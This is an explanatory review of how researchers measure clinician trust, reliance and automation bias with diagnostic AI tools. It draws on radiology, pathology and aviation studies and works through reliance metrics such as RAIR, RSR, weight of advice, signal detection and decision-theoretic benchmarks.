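# Measuring clinician trust and automation bias in diagnostic AI, task by task and condition by condition

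## Diagnostic AI and the meaning of trust, reliance and automation bias

Diagnostic assistants are programs that mark a finding, give a score or propose a diagnosis for a clinician, who makes the final decision. Radiologists use them on scans and mammograms, emergency departments use them on X-rays of suspected fractures, and researchers have tried language models on written case histories. The accuracy of the final diagnosis therefore depends on both the software's accuracy and when the clinician follows its advice. The main worry in this field is automation bias, the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own checking, though clinicians also disregard advice that would have helped them.

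Suppose a radiology resident opens an MR angiogram, a scan of the brain's arteries, to look for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall that can burst and bleed. Software has already highlighted a spot on the right middle cerebral artery. The spot is an infundibulum, a harmless funnel-shaped widening where a small branch leaves the vessel. The resident might have passed over it without the software, but the highlighting makes her look again, feel less sure, and recommend a follow-up MRI.

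In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read twenty scans twice, once with a commercial AI assistant and once without, at least four weeks apart. Ten of the scans had at least one mark falsely indicating an aneurysm. Three of the readers were residents with six to twelve months of neuroradiology experience. They rated the falsely marked spots "certainly not" an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the assistant and in 7 of 30 with it. Their requests for a follow-up MRI of those spots rose from 9 to 21. Three experienced neuroradiologists gave the "certainly not" rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the assistant. The study design favoured reliance on the assistant, because the investigators first showed all readers five correctly marked scans to build confidence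 in it and told them to look at the marks before the plain images.

### Trust, reliance and the errors that follow

Trust is an attitude, measured with questionnaires, whereas reliance is behaviour, measured by counting decisions. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later writers still draw on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. In their account, beliefs about a tool shape this attitude, which in turn shapes the intention to rely on the tool. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time can all affect whether the person acts on that intention.

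Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) use "over-reliance" for accepting wrong advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting right advice. They warn against using simple agreement with the software as a measure. A clinician who accepts every output of a very accurate tool will score well without exercising any judgement, and agreement also includes cases where the clinician would have given the same answer without the tool. Formulas that compare decisions before and after advice account for these cases. Their review found 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance, 20 of which recruited novices, so findings from this general literature may not transfer to doctors.

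Automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, produces errors of commission and omission. A commission error is following wrong automated advice, as when the resident sends a patient with an infundibulum for another MRI. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. Sánchez (2026) gives an example from breast screening in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Ten readers from the British health service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI marks. For cancers the software failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the software and 39% with it. The investigators deliberately included many software errors in the test set, so the size of that drop is a poor guide to routine screening.

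Complacency is checking an automated system less than its known reliability warrants. A complacent clinician may make no errors until the software fails. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found that complacency arises in both experts and beginners when several tasks compete for their attention. It concluded that complacency overlaps with automation bias because attention is central to both. Some of the aneurysm readers raised the danger of complacency themselves. Many also assumed that the manufacturer must have tuned the product to catch nearly everything, and showed little concern about aneurysms it might miss.

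Clinicians also make mistakes unaided, so a wrong answer after wrong advice does not by itself demonstrate automation bias. Without the software's marks, the residents requested an MRI in 9 of 30 readings of those harmless spots. Only the 12 additional requests they made with the marks can count as an effect of the software, and estimating that number requires having people read the same cases without it.

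### When trust and reliance come apart

Clinicians can think poorly of a tool and still follow its advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists eight chest X-rays with suggested diagnoses, two of which were wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but some radiologists saw it labelled as coming from an AI system. Radiologists rated the AI-labelled advice as lower in quality, but the label had no detectable effect on their diagnoses, which were far less accurate after wrong advice under either label. The difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or the radiologists may have expressed more scepticism than they felt. The experiment cannot show which explanation is correct.

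*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) found a similar split in a different group of participants, mostly nurses, who reported lower trust in wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them. Fear of litigation may also lead clinicians to act on AI output they don't trust. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI mark even if they doubted it, although nobody observed them doing so.

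There is less evidence in medicine for the reverse pattern, in which clinicians trust a tool but seldom use it. Lee and See describe operators who trust a system and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or who find that the effort outweighs the benefit. An emergency physician might trust an ECG program that opens in a separate window but skip it during a crowded night shift. *AI-Based EMG Reporting* (2025), a trial of AI support for reports on electrical tests of muscle and nerve, predicts that busy clinicians will bypass tools that add steps, but this is an opinion that the trial did not measure. Low uptake alone does not establish the pattern either. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists switched to the right answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases in which they had first been wrong and the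 AI right. That is marked under-reliance, but their trust scores were also lower than those of a general audience in a comparable experiment, so distrust may explain much of it.

### Forms of advice and their place in the work

The coloured spot on the angiogram is about the simplest form of advice. Other image tools shade a suspicious region as a heatmap. Some tools give a numerical risk score. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) showed radiology residents an estimated percentage risk of malignancy. Other tools assign the case a category on a clinical scale, such as BI-RADS for breast imaging. In the version those residents used, the scale ran from 1 and 2 for benign findings to 4 and 5 for probable cancer. Other programs use symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to list possible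 diagnoses, sometimes ranked, and language models write free text with reasons.

These forms differ in how easily a clinician can check them. Sánchez suggests that a reader can inspect a marked region with little effort, whereas checking a fluent, argued diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one from scratch. The trials in that review fit this idea, though none tested it directly. They show gains in detecting cancers and polyps but no measurable gain when physicians used GPT-4 on complex written cases. Checking also matters in US law. Under guidance on decision-support software (FDA, 2026), a program can escape regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves and so need not rely primarily on them. Software that analyses a medical image remains a device even if clinicians can review its recommendations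 in this way.

AI advice can also come at different points in the work. Clinicians may see it together with the case, as the aneurysm readers did, or only after committing to an answer. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), people reading radiographs answered before they saw a heatmap and a yes-or-no AI decision, so the investigators could record who switched and in which direction. In triage, the software sorts the queue so that clinicians reach urgent cases sooner. Sánchez cites a trial in four stroke centres in which automatic detection of blocked brain arteries, combined with group messaging, brought treatment forward by about 11 minutes.

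Triage can influence the diagnosis as well as the timing. One physician interviewed for *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* (2026), on a chest X-ray triage programme, said that a briefing on the tool's high sensitivity reassured her that a film it reported as normal probably was normal. In breast screening, two people usually read each mammogram, but AI can replace one of them. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) reports that human second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion from AI than from a colleague, which complicates the usual worry about deference to AI. But final accuracy was lower when AI read first, 80.8% against 85.0%, because the software raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

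### Deciding whether the advice was right

Every measure of appropriate reliance needs a reference diagnosis, the best available account of what the patient had. For the aneurysm scans, two senior neuroradiologists reviewed each case independently and agreed on all twenty. Catheter angiography, the more definitive test, was available for only one. Studies of chest X-rays often use a CT scan taken within a few days as the reference, and a tool's detection rate then depends heavily on whether they count abnormalities that are not visible on the X-ray. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (2026) began with 3,573 abnormalities that CT had confirmed, of which radiologists could see 1,981 on the paired X-ray. A tool that found all the visible abnormalities and no others would have a detection rate of 100% against the visible set and 55% against the full CT list.

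Sensitivity is the share of cases with the disease that a reader or tool detects. Specificity is the share of cases without the disease that the reader or tool correctly clears. Raising one usually lowers the other somewhat. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities* (2026) counted all findings together on 500 films. The software had a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 63.9%, while one of the radiologists it was meant to support had 80.6% and 93.2%. Someone using that software would have fair reason to be reassured when it leaves a film unmarked, but good reason to check closely any film it marks.

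How often a mark is right also depends on prevalence, the share of the people examined who have the disease. Kim and colleagues put the prevalence of brain aneurysms at about 2%. At that prevalence, a hypothetical tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, run on 1,000 people, would mark 18 of the 20 who have an aneurysm and wrongly mark 98 of the 980 who don't. Fewer than one in six marked patients would have an aneurysm, so a radiologist who dismisses most of the marks may be relying on the tool appropriately. Real alerts can be right even less often. Sánchez summarises an external check of a widely used sepsis predictor, which found that 12% of its alerts were correct. Experiments usually raise the prevalence, or the rate of software errors, to get enough cases to analyse, so what readers learn in them about how far to trust a tool may not hold in the clinic.

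### Why the task and the condition matter

An average can hide changes in opposite directions. Across all nine aneurysm readers, specificity was 0.79 both with and without the software. With the software, it fell from 0.81 to 0.66 among the residents but rose in both more experienced groups. With so few readers, none of these changes was statistically significant, but the unchanged average is not evidence that the software's marks affected no one.

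Averages over diseases and over kinds of judgement have the same weakness. "Condition" here means the disease or finding, such as pneumothorax (air that has leaked into the space around the lung) or breast cancer. "Task" means the judgement the clinician makes: detecting a lesion, grading it, naming the diagnosis or choosing the next step.

*Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (2026) tested one product at hospitals in two countries and found it strongest on pneumothorax and fractures and weaker on subtle or diffuse abnormalities. Accuracy can also vary within a single condition. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (2026) reported a sensitivity of 97.4% for large pneumothoraces and 44.9% for small ones on X-rays of patients lying on their backs, where free air is harder to see. The software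 wrongly marked only 19 of 340 unaffected sides of the chest. A physician using it would be justified in taking a mark seriously, and in treating the absence of a mark as good evidence against a large pneumothorax but poor evidence against a small one.

Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for trust that distinguishes between a machine's functions, and some clinicians appear to have it. *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* (2026) reports 56 clinicians' answers to a survey about a fracture-detection tool. Of these, 54 said the tool increased their confidence when it flagged a fracture, but only 32 said it made them more confident in ruling one out. A single question about overall trust, which 38 answered favourably, does not show that difference.

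Clinicians' own skill also varies by task. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues asked 20 radiology residents to assign a BI-RADS category and choose the next step for 15 invented breast cases, presented as written reports without images. When the AI risk estimate was correct, early-stage residents chose the right next step in 92% of readings of malignant cases but the right category in only 44%. In at least 48% of those readings, they therefore chose the right next step but the wrong category.

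Wrong estimates made both judgements less accurate. Over all cases, the early-stage residents' accuracy fell from 57.3% to 38.7% on the category and from 77.3% to 45.3% on the next step. The researchers conclude that automation bias is more evident in management than in grading. The drop was larger for the next step, but the published comparisons test each drop separately, not against each other, and 20 residents is a small group.

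Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that matching trust to a tool's reliability presupposes a known correct answer and a fixed set of options, and that researchers have applied the idea in fields such as medical diagnosis without examining whether those assumptions hold. The objection is weak when the question is whether a spot on an artery is an aneurysm, because a catheter angiogram could largely settle it. It is stronger when a study scores the next step as right or wrong, such as whether a frail patient with a doubtful spot should undergo that angiogram, which is invasive and can cause complications. The right answer to that question depends partly on what the patient wants, which a reference standard agreed in advance by two experts cannot include.

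## Calculating reliance from clinicians' decisions before and after AI advice

When a case has a reference diagnosis, investigators can score the clinician's first judgement, the AI's advice, and the clinician's final judgement each as right or wrong, which gives eight possible combinations. Most measures of reliance divide the number of cases in some of these combinations by the number in others, and the same decisions can give a rate of 7% or 85% depending on the denominator.

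### The eight outcomes of a case

Raees and Papangelis found three ways of labelling these outcomes. Ten of their 22 experiments used the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final judgement. Another ten used the appropriateness view, which also includes the first judgement and leaves out cases where the clinician and the AI agreed from the start. Two used the dominance view, which labels all eight outcomes by whether they helped or harmed the decision.

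| First judgement | Advice | Final judgement | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
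| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

Correcting a mistake after good advice counts as "appropriate reliance" in one column and "beneficial over-reliance" in another, where "over" means only that the clinician followed the AI against her own first view. Anyone comparing published rates of over-reliance therefore has to check which rows the investigators counted.

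The views also differ on cases where the clinician's initial decision and the AI's advice are both wrong. Suppose a physician reads a chest X-ray as clear, the software does too, and the patient has a pneumothorax. Under the traditional view, this counts as over-reliance, although the physician would have missed the pneumothorax anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, exclude such cases because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or already held the same opinion. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes them for the same reason.

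The exclusion can hide harm caused by the advice. The physician might have looked at the film again if the software had not agreed with her. Her answer is the same before and after the advice, so no formula that counts changed answers can detect this harm. Investigators could detect it only by giving other physicians the same chance to reconsider without any advice.

Scoring answers only as right or wrong also loses information when there are more than two possible diagnoses. A physician might first suspect heart failure, then switch to pneumonia because the software suggests it, when the patient actually has a clot in the lung. Both answers are wrong, so the case goes into the top row of the table and drops out of the appropriateness view, even though the physician followed the advice. For tools that suggest diagnoses from a long list, investigators therefore need to record the answers as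 well as whether they were correct.

### Two conditions worked through

The numbers in this example are invented. A clinician decides whether condition A is present in 200 cases and condition B in another 200. For each case, she answers, sees the AI's answer, and answers again.

| Outcome | First judgement, advice, final judgement | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | Wrong, right, right | 24 | 54 |
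| Stayed wrong | Wrong, right, wrong | 6 | 6 |
| Held firm | Right, wrong, right | 12 | 6 |
| Gave way | Right, wrong, wrong | 3 | 14 |
| Both right throughout | Right, right, right | 150 | 100 |
| Both wrong throughout | Wrong, wrong, wrong | 5 | 20 |
| All cases | | 200 | 200 |

The AI is wrong in 20 cases of condition A and 40 of condition B. Advice raises the clinician's accuracy from 82.5% to 93% for A and from 60% to 80% for B, so on accuracy alone the software looks more helpful for B. The next table defines the common measures using the outcome names above. "Disagreements" are cases in which the clinician's first judgement differed from the advice. There are 45 for A and 80 for B.

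| Measure | Formula | A | B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before advice | First judgements right ÷ all cases | 82.5% | 60% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy after advice | Final judgements right ÷ all cases | 93% | 80% | 86.5% |
| Agreement fraction | Final judgements matching the advice ÷ all cases | 91% | 94% | 92.5% |
| Switch fraction | (Corrected + gave way) ÷ disagreements | 60% | 85% | 76% |
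| Over-reliance | Gave way ÷ disagreements | 6.7% | 17.5% | 13.6% |
| Under-reliance | Stayed wrong ÷ disagreements | 13.3% | 7.5% | 9.6% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Corrected ÷ (corrected + stayed wrong) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Held firm ÷ (held firm + gave way) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Negative consultations, of all readings | Gave way ÷ all cases | 1.5% | 7% | 4.25% |
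| Negative consultations, of opportunities | Gave way ÷ (held firm + gave way) | 20% | 70% | 49% |

The agreement fraction is high for both conditions, mainly because the clinician and the AI were both right from the start in most cases. It is slightly higher for B, where the clinician handles wrong advice far worse. The switch fraction excludes cases of initial agreement, but it counts switches from right to wrong the same as switches from wrong to right.

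Over-reliance and under-reliance separate those two directions. The formulas that Raees and Papangelis collected divide both by all disagreements, so each rate also depends on the number of cases where the behaviour it describes could not occur. If condition B had 80 more cases in which the clinician was first wrong and the AI right, over-reliance would fall from 17.5% to 8.75%, even though she would still switch to the AI's answer in 14 of the 20 cases where she had been right and the AI wrong.

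RAIR and RSR avoid this by dividing only by the cases in which the behaviour could occur. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates Schemmer's formulas case by case. RAIR's denominator includes every case with a wrong first judgement and right advice, whatever the person finally decides. RSR's denominator includes every case with a right first judgement and wrong advice. The dermatologists who seldom switched to the AI's right answer had a RAIR of 0.10.

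Neither figure is informative alone, because a clinician who accepts all advice has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), RAIR was higher when explanations included examples than when they only showed which features had influenced the AI, but RSR was lower with examples than with no explanation.

RAIR and RSR do not measure how often the opportunities arise or how serious the errors are. The pooled RSR of 0.51 also does not describe the clinician's behaviour in either condition, and it would change with the mix of cases even if her behaviour stayed the same.

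A negative consultation is a case in the "gave way" row. The example has 17, which is 4.25% of all 400 readings but 49% of the 35 opportunities for one. The 4.25% measures how often this kind of error reaches the final reading, and the 49% measures how often the clinician gives way when the AI contradicts a right answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an automation bias rate of 7% among pathologists, with all AI-assisted readings as the denominator. Condition B also has a rate of 7% on that basis, although the clinician gave way in 70% of opportunities. A low rate per reading could equally come from software that is seldom wrong or from clinicians who seldom give way.

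For condition B alone, published studies could report the same clinician's over-reliance as 7% of readings, 17.5% of disagreements or 70% of opportunities. The traditional view gives 85%, because it counts all 34 wrong final answers among the 40 cases with wrong advice, including the 20 in which she was wrong before she saw the advice.

The rate per reading is the product of three proportions: how often the AI is wrong, how often the clinician is first right in those cases, and how often she then follows the wrong advice. The last proportion is the rate per opportunity. For condition B, the rate per reading is 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.07. A hospital with a different version of the software could substitute its own error rate if its clinicians respond to wrong advice in the same way.

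### Weight of advice for numerical estimates

Some judgements are numbers, such as the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample or a patient's risk of cancer. People often move part of the way towards advice on such questions, so a count of switches would miss much of its influence. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

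A pathologist who first estimates 20% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a weight of advice of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier work in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a 2022 experiment in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk moved about 54% of the way.

The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. A clinician who starts at 30%, sees advice of 31% and finishes at 35% has a weight of 5. Moving away from the advice gives a negative weight. Researchers often replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can mask the true size of the effect.

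They describe an alternative that always lies between 0 and 1. It is the distance between the first and final estimates, divided by the sum of that distance and the distance from the final estimate to the advice. This score doesn't distinguish movement towards the advice from movement away from it. A pathologist who starts at 30%, sees advice of 40% and drops to 20% scores 0.33, the same as someone who moved a third of the way towards the advice.

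Researchers can also use regression to estimate how much the clinician's first estimate and the AI's advice each contribute to the final estimate. This is less reliable when the clinician and the AI work from the same image, because their estimates tend to rise and fall together.

None of these versions accounts for whether the advice was right. Moving halfway towards an error gives the same weight as moving halfway towards the truth, so investigators need to report the weight separately for accurate and inaccurate advice. Small shifts can also matter more than large ones. If a laboratory needs at least 25% tumour cells for a DNA test, a shift from 24% to 26% changes the decision, while a shift from 40% to 70% does not.

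### How many wrong-advice cases each condition needs

The RSR for condition B comes from only 20 of the 200 cases. If a clinician gives way in 14 of those 20, the 95% confidence interval for her rate of giving way is about 48% to 85%, using Wilson's method, which suits small samples. For condition A, where she gives way in 3 of 15, the interval is about 7% to 45%. These samples are large enough to show a gap of 50 percentage points, but probably not one of 20.

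To estimate the rate for condition B to within about 10 percentage points, investigators would need about 80 opportunities. The clinician is first right in only half of the wrong-advice cases, so investigators would need about 160 of those. With an AI that is wrong 20% of the time, that means about 800 cases of condition B. Clinicians' responses to AI errors are harder to measure when the AI is more accurate, because the errors are rarer. Condition A would need only about 82 wrong-advice cases, but the AI is wrong half as often there, so collecting them would take about 820 cases.

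Comparing two conditions takes more data than describing one. An experiment needs about 90 opportunities to switch in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference when clinicians switch to the AI's advice 30% of the time in one condition and 50% in the other.

These calculations treat every reading as independent. But several clinicians usually read the same images, and one convincing false mark can mislead most of them. Suppose 20 clinicians all begin with the right answer on the same ten films and then see wrong advice. If readings of the same film have a correlation of 0.1, the 200 readings provide about as much information as 69 independent ones. Adding readers therefore cannot fully make up for having few cases with wrong advice.

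Schemmer and colleagues avoided the shortage by selecting their cases. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from a program that was 86% accurate. But they chose 16 reviews, half of which the program got wrong, so its advice on those reviews was no more accurate than chance.

In the experiment, highlighting the words that had influenced the program raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, while RSR went from 72% to 69%, a change that was not statistically significant. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that participants were not simply following more advice, because RSR would then have fallen significantly. But their published test result implies a 95% interval for the change in RSR from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5, so the sample was too small to rule out a loss in RSR as large as the gain in RAIR.

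### When the clinician gives a first answer

Calculating RAIR and RSR requires an answer given before the advice is shown, and 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis asked for one. But answering first may change how people use the advice. A clinician who has committed herself to "no fracture" may defend that answer, which would raise RSR and lower RAIR. She has also examined the image properly before seeing the AI's marks, which she might not do in a clinic where the marks appear with the image. Such an experiment could therefore underestimate automation bias in routine work.

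Some evidence, though not from clinicians, suggests that answering before seeing the AI's advice affects how people rely on it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed an online experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants saw the AI's prediction together with the question, and others answered before seeing it. The original investigators had found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, people who answered first followed the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, but they were slightly worse at choosing which predictions to follow.

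Showing the advice with the case is closer to how many clinical products work, but it leaves no first answer to compare with the final one. Investigators must instead compare clinicians who saw wrong advice with clinicians who read the same cases unaided. In condition B, unaided clinicians would be wrong in 20 of the 40 wrong-advice cases and clinicians with advice in 34, a rise of 35 percentage points. That is a sound estimate of the average harm, but it does not identify which decisions changed. If wrong advice misled some clinicians and prompted others to look again and find the right answer, the rise would show only the net effect.

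Some experiments have clinicians read every case twice, once with AI and once without, several weeks apart so that they forget the images. The reading without AI serves as the first answer, so clinicians don't have to give one just before seeing the advice. But clinicians sometimes read the same image differently a second time even without AI, and the comparison mixes this inconsistency with the effect of the AI.

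Suppose a radiologist reads 100 films, gets 80 right, and reads them again a month later without any AI. She might now get 10 of those 80 wrong. If the software had given wrong advice in the second session, the usual calculation would count all 10 as negative consultations. Her inconsistency can only add to this count, because the calculation uses only cases she first got right, and on a yes-or-no question any change to a right answer makes it wrong. Inconsistency also inflates RAIR, since she would have corrected some of her first errors on a second reading without AI.

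Investigators can correct for this by having the same clinicians, or a comparable group, repeat the reading without AI. If the radiologist changes 24 of the 80 right answers after wrong advice and 10 without advice, about 14 changes are attributable to the AI. This control is especially important when investigators compare conditions. Clinicians are likely to be less consistent on a small, faint pneumothorax than on a large one, so without the control, the small one could appear to produce more automation bias even if the AI influenced both readings equally.

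Comparing overall rates between sessions, as the aneurysm experiment did with requests for a follow-up MRI, avoids much of the problem because random changes in both directions tend to cancel out. Half the readers should still begin with the AI session, or the effect of practice will be mixed with the effect of the software.

### Separating better discrimination from a changed threshold

A clinician can detect more disease with AI because she has become better at telling diseased from healthy patients, or because she has become more willing to call any case suspicious. Signal detection analysis separates these two effects. It assumes that each case gives her some strength of evidence for disease, that this evidence is stronger on average in patients who have the disease, and that she answers "yes" when it passes a threshold. Discrimination is how far apart diseased and healthy cases seem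 to her, and a greater willingness to call cases suspicious is a lower threshold.

If the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, two formulas give these quantities:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(false-positive rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, d′ ("d-prime") measures discrimination, and c measures the threshold. A negative c means the reader leans towards answering "yes". The false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity.

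For example, a reader with 80% sensitivity and a 20% false-positive rate without AI has a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. With one tool, she reaches 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate. Her d′ rises to 2.56 and c stays at 0, so she has become better at distinguishing positive from negative cases. With another tool, she also reaches 90% sensitivity, but her false-positive rate rises to 34%. Her d′ is then 1.69, almost the same as without AI, and c drops to −0.43. She could have achieved the same result without AI by reporting more borderline findings.

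The same analysis works for reliance, with correct advice as the signal and following advice as the response. Among disagreements, RAIR is the share of correct advice that the clinician accepts, and 1 − RSR is the share of wrong advice that she accepts. In condition A these are 0.80 and 0.20, which gives a d′ of 1.68. In condition B they are 0.90 and 0.70, which gives a d′ of 0.76 and a c of −0.90. She is more willing to follow advice about B than about A, and worse at telling whether it is correct.

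Greater willingness to accept advice would not by itself have lowered her RSR to 0.30. If her d′ had stayed at 1.68 while she accepted 90% of right advice, she would have accepted about 34% of wrong advice, giving an RSR of about 0.66. Most of the fall from 0.80 to 0.30 therefore reflects poorer discrimination between right and wrong advice, so a general warning to trust the software less would leave much of the problem in place. The split between willingness and discrimination is approximate because the two acceptance rates come from different cases. The cases she first got wrong may well have been harder, and she may have been less sure of them.

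*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives a real example of a higher score without evidence of better discrimination. Adding written explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on whether people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and the paper cautions against taking the gain as evidence that people had become better at telling the two apart.

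### A benchmark for the best achievable decision

Signal detection analysis describes how well the clinician sorts good advice from bad, but it does not establish how well anyone could have sorted it. For that, Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who knows the relevant probabilities. This decision-maker sees the case, the person's own answer and the advice, and chooses whichever answer has the better expected result. The method uses four scores:

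- The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always keeping the human answer or always taking the AI's.
- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score when choosing case by case.
- The constrained benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score when it must accept the same share of conflicting advice as the person did.
- The actual score is what the person achieved.

Two losses follow, each as a share of the possible gain over the baseline:

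Reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following too much or too little advice overall. Discrimination loss comes from following the wrong pieces of it.

For condition B, the baseline is 160 right answers out of 200, the score from always accepting the AI's answer. With advice, the clinician also scored 160, which was 20 percentage points better than without it but no better than the software alone. If every case contained enough clues to show who was right, the benchmark would be 180, because she would miss only the 20 cases in which her initial answer and the AI's were both wrong. She accepted the advice in 68 of 80 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker who had to accept 68 would take all 60 pieces of right advice and 8 of the wrong ones,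 and would score 172. The gap between the baseline and the benchmark is 20, so her reliance loss is (180 − 172) ÷ 20, or 0.40, and her discrimination loss is (172 − 160) ÷ 20, or 0.60.

In condition A the clinician scored 186, better than the AI's 180. The same calculation gives a reliance loss of 0.20 and a discrimination loss of 0.40. Her reliance loss comes from accepting too little advice, since 30 of the 45 conflicting recommendations were right and she followed only 27.

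It is generous to assume that every case contains enough clues to tell good advice from bad. Guo and colleagues treat this kind of calculation as an upper limit, and obtain a lower one by grouping similar cases and estimating who is usually right in each group. If the condition B cases contained no such clues, the best policy would be to accept all the advice, because the AI is right in 60 of the 80 disagreements. Even an ideal decision-maker would then have an RSR of zero. A low RSR therefore shows that the clinician tended to accept wrong advice, but not that they could have known better.

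Two of the reanalyses show how the benchmark can change the interpretation of a result. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker consulting both would have done little better than the AI alone. In another, on law school admission questions, participants followed the AI too often, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so lowering their overall trust would have helped much less than showing them where the AI tends to fail. Both experiments used lay participants, but researchers have since applied a related Bayesian benchmark to radiologists reading chest X-rays.

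The method assumes a choice between the human answer and the AI's, so it does not cover a pathologist who settles on a percentage between the two. It also needs a value for every kind of result, and Benk and Sokol object that it works only when the decision problem has already been specified in this way. The worked example counts every error equally, which few clinicians would accept.

Whether a decision was right can depend on how bad a missed finding is compared with an unnecessary follow-up. In the hypothetical screening for brain aneurysms, about 16% of the marks were right. If missing an aneurysm is three times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up, a radiologist who can't tell which marks are right should follow one only when it has more than a 25% chance of being right, so she should dismiss them all. If missing an aneurysm is ten times as bad, the cut-off drops to about 9% and she should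 follow them all.

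## Simulator experiments in aviation and process control

When a clinician follows wrong advice, it is often unclear whether she could have recognized the error. Psychologists who study pilots and plant operators avoided this problem by building simulators with instruments that are always correct. Anyone who follows an automated aid when those instruments contradict it has made an avoidable mistake, so investigators can count errors without asking experts to agree on a reference diagnosis. Some simulators also record which instruments people look at before they accept the aid's advice.

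### A flight task with an imperfect aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment she ran with Mosier and Burdick on 80 undergraduates. Each student used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol aligned with a moving target, the task that needed the most constant attention. Students also pressed a coloured button when the aircraft passed a marker on a map, another button when a gauge entered its red zone, and a reset button when three gauges did so at once. There were 100 of these events over eight runs of about eight minutes each.

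Half the students had an aid that announced events on the screen and told them how to respond. It failed to announce 6 events, and for another 6 it gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted. These students knew that the aid could miss events or give faulty instructions, and that the map and gauges were always accurate. The other half had the same map and gauges but no aid.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
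|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The six unannounced events were the same for everyone, so boredom or a difficult task cannot explain the extra misses among students with the aid. Commission errors were even more common. Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. Students without the aid received no instructions, so there is no unaided rate for comparison.

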